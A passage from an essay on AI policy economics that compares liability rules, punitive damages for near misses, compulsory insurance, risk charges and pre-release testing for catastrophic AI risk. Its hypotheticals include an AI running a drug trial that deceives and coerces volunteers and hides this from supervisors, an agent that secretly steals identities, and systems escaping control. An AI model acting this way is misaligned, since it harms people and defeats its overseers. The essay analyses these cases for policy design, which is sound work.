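Premise 3 is therefore defensible only in a weaker form. Benefits and catastrophic losses can be compared by how well people's lives go, but someone has to judge how much one person's gain counts against another's death and how much future generations count. Adding up dollars is a reasonable shortcut if each person's risk is well below 1%, most of the people exposed share in the gains, and the total includes what extinction would destroy besides their own lives. At 10%, no realistic payment would make most people willing to accept the risk. A large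 enough benefit might still justify imposing the risk, but only by outweighing the harm to people who were not compensated.

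## Taxes, subsidies and liability rules when both externalities are present

If governments make AI developers pay for harm to others but nobody pays them for benefits to others, developers will never build some systems that would do more good than harm. Ramakrishnan's medical chatbot in section 1 is a small example. This problem arises with taxes as well as lawsuits, and it shrinks as developers capture more of the benefit.

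### Would developers still build?

Weil answers that developers would still have very strong incentives to invest (section 2). We can test this with the $10 trillion system from section 4, which costs $100 billion to build. A catastrophe would cost $8,000 trillion. Suppose the developer has to pay the whole expected loss from whatever risk remains after it has made the system as safe as it can. Ignoring the cost of those precautions, it would still build at the following levels of remaining risk.

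| Share of the benefit | Revenue | Highest remaining risk |
|---|---|---|
| 2.2% (Nordhaus's estimate) | $220 billion | 1 in 67,000 |
| 5% | $500 billion | 1 in 20,000 |
| 20% | $2 trillion | 1 in 4,200 |
| 100% (society's view) | $10 trillion | 1 in 800 |

Weil is right about systems that developers can make very safe, because even a developer that captures a tiny share of the benefits would build them. But a developer that captures 5% would abandon any system with a remaining risk between one in 20,000 and one in 800, even though society would want it built. Weil also writes that strict liability, properly applied, discourages innovation only when the risks exceed the expected benefits, but this is true only if the developer receives all the benefits.

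It is better to pay for the benefits separately, with grants, tax credits and prizes for the kinds of AI that help other people. Congress already spends billions of dollars on such subsidies. Excusing developers from paying for the risk they impose is also a subsidy, but a badly aimed one, because it is worth most to the most dangerous projects. For the $10 trillion system, the exemption is worth $800 billion if the risk of catastrophe is 0.01% and $80 trillion if it is 1%.

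### Damages for near misses

Courts normally award compensatory damages, which cover the harm a victim suffered. These can't deter a developer from risking a catastrophe that would bankrupt it or destroy the courts. Weil therefore proposes that when a smaller accident reveals such a risk, courts charge the developer for it through punitive damages, which are awarded on top of compensation.

In his example, an AI system runs a clinical trial for a risky drug. It can't find enough volunteers honestly, so it deceives and coerces people into taking part and hides this from its supervisors. The drug injures 100 of them, each of whom suffers $100,000 of harm. The jury also finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. The damages would be:

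Compensation = 100 × $100,000 = $10 million

Punitive damages = 0.2% × $1 trillion = $2 billion

Each victim would receive $20 million on top of the $100,000. This would give the developer a reason to prevent a catastrophe, even though no court could make it pay for one.

American courts usually require proof of malice or recklessness before they award punitive damages. They also rarely allow punitive damages to be a large multiple of the compensation, and here they are 200 times as large. Weil thinks state courts or legislatures could drop the requirement to prove malice or recklessness. The limit on the multiple is harder to remove because it comes partly from the Constitution.

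The damages also have to allow for the chance that no near miss happens. If a system like the one in the example had a one-in-four chance of causing an accident that led to a lawsuit, a $2 billion award would mean its developer expected to pay only $500 million. The award would have to be $8 billion to bring the expected payment back to $2 billion. Weil accepts that the method fails where a catastrophe would come without any smaller accident first.

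Weil's proposal is also limited by what a company can pay. In his AXRP interview, he imagined a system that had one chance in 10,000 of killing a million people and one chance in a million of causing human extinction. At $10 million per life, the punitive damages would be $81 billion, which a company worth $1 trillion could pay. But once the chance of extinction reaches one in 80,000, the damages exceed everything the company owns. The proposal would let courts charge for much larger harms than they can now, but they still couldn't fully charge for a 1% risk of extinction from a single system.

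Developers might also learn to prevent embarrassing small accidents without making a catastrophe any less likely. Weil would therefore award the largest punitive damages in cases where the precautions that would have prevented the accident would also have reduced catastrophic risk.

All of this requires juries to estimate the probability of something that didn't happen. The economist Robin Hanson earlier suggested a fixed formula in which damages grow with the number of warning signs present, such as whether the system was improving itself. Weil objects that the formula gives every sign the same weight and that many signs are matters of degree. He would let juries hear experts from both sides. Jury errors would do little harm as long as the estimates were not consistently too high or too low, because developers respond to what they expect to pay on average.

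### Why not simply tax AI?

Weil used to campaign for a carbon tax, but he explained on the AXRP podcast why he doesn't want a similar tax on AI. A tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage whoever emits it, so governments know what to tax. Lawsuits work badly for carbon because nobody can trace a particular flood to a particular car. He thinks lawsuits suit AI better than a tax does, because victims can often identify the system that harmed them, while two systems of the same size can differ enormously in how dangerous they are.

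A tax on size would charge a careful developer as much as a careless one. Weil would rather tax misalignment, which occurs when an AI system pursues goals its developers or users didn't intend. AI researchers sometimes call the extra cost of building an aligned system the "alignment tax". Weil wants liability to act as a "misalignment tax" larger than the alignment tax.

Liability does much less to encourage safety research, because companies that didn't pay for the research also benefit from it. Suppose a new method for detecting deception by AI systems would cost $3 billion to develop and would save each of five companies $1 billion in expected damages. Together they would save $5 billion, but no company would pay $3 billion to save itself $1 billion. Raising damages enough would make the research worthwhile for one of them, but a prize or a public research grant would do so more directly.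 Weil adds that liability has little influence on government agencies, which are often immune from lawsuits and care more about politics than money. Victims may also be unable to collect damages from a foreign developer with no assets in their country.

### Hylton's legal version of netting

Keith Hylton, a law professor at Boston University, has a theory of strict liability that accounts for both externalities. A company that takes reasonable care must still pay for the accidents it causes under strict liability, but not under a negligence rule. If courts judge reasonable care correctly, both rules make companies careful, but strict liability also makes a dangerous activity more expensive, so companies do less of it.

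Hylton argues that strict liability is desirable when an activity's risks to others clearly exceed its benefits to others even when reasonable care is taken, as with blasting in a city. If the two are about equal, negligence is better, because a company that ignores both will do about the right amount of the activity. If the benefits are larger, strict liability would discourage an activity that society already has too little of.

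Hylton's theory nets benefits against risk more defensibly than the cancellation argument does, because it counts only the risk that remains after reasonable care. A company therefore can't use its benefits to excuse carelessness. Under the theory, the $10 trillion system should face strict liability if that remaining risk is above section 4's break-even level of about 0.12%, and negligence if it is below.

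The theory depends on courts requiring enough care, and Weil doubts that they would. When an SUV hits a pedestrian, courts ask whether the driver was drunk or speeding, but not whether the trip was worth the risk or whether a lighter car would have done. Weil expects them to ask similarly narrow questions about AI, such as whether a company used well-established safety methods, but not whether anyone knew enough to build such a system safely.

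Suppose those established methods cost $50 billion. In section 4's example, they would lower the risk to 0.07% and leave an expected loss of about $5.4 trillion. Since this is less than the $9.5 trillion benefit to others, Hylton's theory would favour a negligence rule, and the developer would have no legal reason to take more care. But spending another $63 billion on care would remove almost all of that loss. Strict liability would give the developer a reason to spend it, provided courts could collect the damages.

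American judges decide as a question of law whether an activity is dangerous enough for strict liability. To follow Hylton, a judge would also have to decide which externality is larger, which means estimating both the value of AI's spillovers and the chance of catastrophe, on which experts disagree enormously. A sensible compromise would be to apply negligence to ordinary errors such as mistaken medical advice, and strict liability to the risk that a frontier system helps someone build a biological weapon or escapes control. The benefits of a chatbot would then not excuse a catastrophic risk from a different part of the developer's work.

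A 2025 Rhode Island bill, Senate Bill 358, which Weil helped to design, would instead change what victims must prove to hold an AI developer liable. Suppose a user asks an AI agent to start a profitable business, and the agent secretly steals people's identities. Under current state law, the victims would have to show that the developer failed to take some specific precaution, which may be impossible. Under the bill, they would have to show that the agent's conduct would have been unlawful for a human, and that neither the user nor anyone who modified the system intended or could have foreseen it.

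### When developers and regulators disagree

Weil prefers liability partly because people disagree about AI risk, and a court can award damages without voters and experts first agreeing on the danger. Guerreiro and colleagues reach nearly the opposite conclusion in the May 2026 version of their paper. In their model, liability fails because the developer is the one who disagrees about the risk.

Suppose a system would earn its developer $10 per user. The regulator expects it to cause other people $15 of harm per user, but the developer expects only $4. If the developer has to pay for any harm after it happens, it still expects to make $6 per user and releases the system, while the regulator expects society to lose $5 per user. Liability would not deter a developer that saw no danger. In the model, liability produces the best result only when the developer and the regulator hold the same beliefs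 and the developer can pay whatever it owes.

A tax based on the regulator's own estimate doesn't have this weakness. At $15 per user, it would stop the release. But the regulator may first want a trial with a limited number of users to find out how dangerous the system is. Optimistic developers want larger trials than the regulator does, because they ignore most of the harm to others and expect good results. A single tax rate would leave some trials too large and others too small. The regulator could set a different rate for each developer if it knew what each one believed, but developers would pretend to be pessimistic to pay less.

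Guerreiro and colleagues therefore prefer the direct control described in section 6, in which the regulator either allows release at once or requires a limited trial before it decides. This works in the model because every developer would choose a larger trial than the regulator wants, so they all run the largest trial allowed. The regulator needs only its own estimate of the harm.

They point to financial regulation as a precedent. More than 50 regulators have adopted trials of this kind since Britain's Financial Conduct Authority introduced them in 2015. Anthropic's release of Claude Mythos to selected organisations in April 2026, under the name Project Glasswing, was a voluntary trial of this kind.

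The result addresses only the risk externality, because the developer in the model charges users everything the system is worth to them. With a capture share of 100%, there is no underpayment to correct. A developer that captures 5% might never build a worthwhile system, even if it had permission to release it. Outcomes in the model are also evaluated using the regulator's beliefs. A regulator that is too pessimistic will keep good systems from the public, and this will still count as a success in the model.

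If nobody can reverse a release, trials are useless, and the best policy in the model is to allow a system only if its expected benefit exceeds its expected harm. Such an approval rule comes too late for a system that escapes during training.

### Compulsory insurance

Another way to deal with an optimistic developer is to make it persuade someone more cautious. Weil would require developers to carry liability insurance, with more cover for more dangerous capabilities. A developer could deploy a system only if it found an affordable policy or raised enough money from investors to cover the risk itself. The premium would reflect the insurer's view of the danger and would be due even if no accident happened.

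Insurance can also make companies less careful, since someone else pays for their accidents. Trout, who works for a company that underwrites AI risks, examines when insurers do enough inspecting and safety research to outweigh this effect. He compares two ways of making insurance compulsory:

- **Broad and shallow.** Many developers and businesses that use AI must buy around $100 million of cover for all sorts of harm, and insurers may exclude catastrophes. Trout expects that insurers would exclude them, and that the largest AI companies would buy their policies from insurers they own themselves. Such a requirement would do little for safety.
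- **Narrow and deep.** Only a few leading developers must buy cover, for at least about $2 billion and specifically for catastrophes such as biological attacks or the failure of critical infrastructure. They can't use insurers they own, and the insurer must have a strong credit rating.

Trout prefers the second, but thinks ordinary insurers would refuse to sell much more than $500 million of this cover. He would encourage developers to form a mutual, an insurer that its customers own together, and threaten to make the insurance industry provide the cover if the developers didn't. American nuclear power companies have such a mutual. Members of an AI mutual would pay for one another's accidents, so they would have reasons to watch one another and share the cost of safety research. This could partly solve the problem of the five companies that wouldn't pay for a useful method on their own.

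But a mutual owned by the leading developers might also give them an excuse to keep out new competitors. The $2 billion coverage limit is also small compared with the harm from a catastrophe. At $10 million per life, it covers 200 deaths, so the insurer has no financial reason to care whether an accident kills 200 people or 200 million. Trout's proposal would reduce the risk of extinction only if the precautions that prevent a $2 billion accident also prevent much worse ones. Even at a premium of 10%, the insurance would cost only $200 million a year, which leading developers could easily afford, so it would hardly reduce the supply of beneficial AI.

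Weil rejects the nuclear precedent's cap on liability. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 made American nuclear companies buy insurance but limited what they could owe beyond it. Regulators knew how to make reactors safe, so strict rules could replace full liability. Since nobody knows how to make very capable AI systems safe, Weil wants developers and their insurers to bear the risk of the worst accidents.

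### Taxes for other purposes

The survey by Faivre and Cen finds two non-Pigouvian purposes for taxes on AI, sharing AI's gains with people who bear its costs and paying for regulators. American regulators could use more funding. Congress provided up to $10 million for the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation for the 2026 budget year, a tiny fraction of what Jones's estimates in section 5 could justify spending on safety.

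Taxes also have practical advantages. Governments already collect and audit them, and the US Senate can pass tax laws by a simple majority, while most other laws need 60 of 100 votes.

For risks from the largest models, Faivre and Cen suggest a tax on unusually high profits. They acknowledge that it would not make dangerous behaviour more expensive, since a developer would owe the same tax on profits from a safe system as from a dangerous one. As an alternative, they consider a lower tax for systems that do well in safety tests. This would reward care, but developers might learn to pass the tests without making their systems much safer.

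ITIF's *Bad Taxes Would Slow AI Innovation* (2026), a column by a Washington think tank, opposes taxes on computing power, automation or tokens. It argues that they would penalise companies for becoming more productive, and that small businesses could least afford them. It recommends that governments worried about losing revenue from wages tax consumption or profits more broadly instead. It also doubts that they will lose much, because if workers' share of national income started at 57%, tax revenue would drop below the previous year's level only if that share fell to 52% within a year.

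ITIF makes a good case against using a tax on AI to replace lost income tax, and agrees with Weil that taxing all AI is a mistake. But it doesn't consider catastrophic risk. It compares a tax on computing power to a tax on tractors during the mechanisation of farming, but tractors carried no risk of human extinction. A charge only on dangerous systems would not apply to most small businesses' AI tools.

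### Four packages compared

In section 4, the developer that captured 5% of the benefit spent $16 billion on care and left a 2% risk of catastrophe. The table shows how four policies would change its behaviour. The tax and the subsidy are each 20% of revenue, and the regulator in the last row approves any system with a risk of 0.1% or less.

| Policy | Care | Pace | Access to benefits |
|---|---|---|---|
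| General AI tax | Risk rises to 2.5% | Slower for all systems | Higher prices, fewer users |
| General AI subsidy | Risk falls to 1.7% | Faster for all systems | Lower prices, more users |
| Charge on risk, with public funding for beneficial uses | Risk falls to 0.0001% | Slower where delay improves safety | Wide where public money pays for it |
| Testing before release | Risk falls to 0.1% | Slower for systems under test | Later, or never if a system fails |

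The tax makes the developer less careful because it leaves the developer with less revenue to protect, as a low capture share does. The subsidy has the opposite effect, but both effects are tiny. To produce the right amount of care, a subsidy would have to raise the developer's revenue from $500 billion to about $8,000 trillion. The subsidy would also reward dangerous systems as much as safe ones and attract more companies into the race.

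With testing, the developer spends $46 billion to reach the 0.1% standard and then stops. The remaining expected loss is $8 trillion, which is most of the system's value. A stricter standard would help, but no regulator could tell from a trial whether a system's risk was 0.001% or 0.0001%.

The charge on risk needs an estimate too, but in this example it works well even when the estimate is wrong. If the regulator consistently puts the risk at a tenth of its true level, the developer still spends $90 billion on care, and the expected loss falls from $160 trillion to about $100 billion. A fixed fee wouldn't have this effect, because it wouldn't fall as the system became safer.

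Errors are more harmful when nobody knows how to reduce the risk. If the true risk is 0.001% and can't go lower, the right charge is $80 billion and the developer builds. A regulator who thought the risk was ten times as high would charge $800 billion and stop a project worth almost $10 trillion. A fixed payment for building the system, as in section 4, would help, and so would public funding for beneficial uses. A government might buy access for hospitals, offer prizes for vaccines or pay for more of the software proofs described in section 2. Such funding would raise developers' revenue and speed up AI somewhat, but developers would still have to pay for the risk they impose.

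The charge and the tests work better together. Test results would give courts, insurers and regulators some evidence about the risk, and the charge would reward developers for doing better than the minimum. A government would still need the power to forbid a system that might cause extinction, because no developer could pay the full charge for it.

### Will governments do this well?

Tabarrok thinks governments have even worse incentives than companies. Most victims of an AI catastrophe would live in other countries or be born after the next election, so politicians gain little by protecting them. They gain more by building weapons before their rivals do and by protecting organised groups, such as copyright holders, from competition. He cites nuclear technology, where governments restricted civilian power stations while racing to build bombs.

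Tabarrok adds that even successful campaigns can backfire. American environmentalists won a law in 1970 that requires environmental reviews of projects. He says it now delays solar and wind farms, while oil and gas projects have exemptions. A campaign for AI safety could likewise lead to rules that delay medical uses of AI but don't restrict military ones.

The replies to his essay include some good counterexamples, such as the Clean Air Act and the bans on leaded petrol and ozone-depleting chemicals. One commenter mentions Germany's early support for solar power, which helped the climate even though German energy policy as a whole was poor. Another points out that a government can restrict private developers whether or not it builds military AI, and that slowing commercial research would slow military AI too.

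Tabarrok's argument is strongest against policies that give officials wide discretion. Officials could delay approvals to protect incumbents, and companies could lobby for exemptions from a tax or a larger share of a subsidy. Courts are harder to lobby, and private insurers lose money if they misjudge the danger. But legislators would still have to write the liability rules and decide how much insurance to require. Tabarrok accepts that private developers face large externalities and may go too fast, so doing nothing also leaves decisions to people with bad incentives.

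Winter and Bullock (2026) argue in *Radical Optionality* that governments can sometimes pursue both safety and innovation. They want governments to hire experts, gather information from developers and prepare flexible legal powers, but to avoid heavy regulation until it is clearly needed. This would cost taxpayers money and put almost no burden on AI companies. California and New York already require leading developers to publish their policies on catastrophic risk.

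If Winter and Bullock are right about the costs, these preparatory measures are worth taking whether AI's external benefits are larger or smaller than its external risks. The measures would also improve the estimates that every charge, premium and approval depends on. But Winter and Bullock go too far when they say that governments should spend almost without limit on such preparation, and that even a 5% chance of some benefit would justify the cost. The case for spending depends on how large the benefit is and what else the money could buy.

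Preparation also only reduces risk if governments eventually act on what they learn. Winter and Bullock warn that recruiting experts and setting up secure testing take years, so they want to start before the danger is obvious. New laws also take time, and the first clear evidence that a government needs them could be the catastrophe itself. A government that follows their advice would therefore be safer if it passed liability and testing laws in advance, to take effect when systems reach specified dangerous capabilities.
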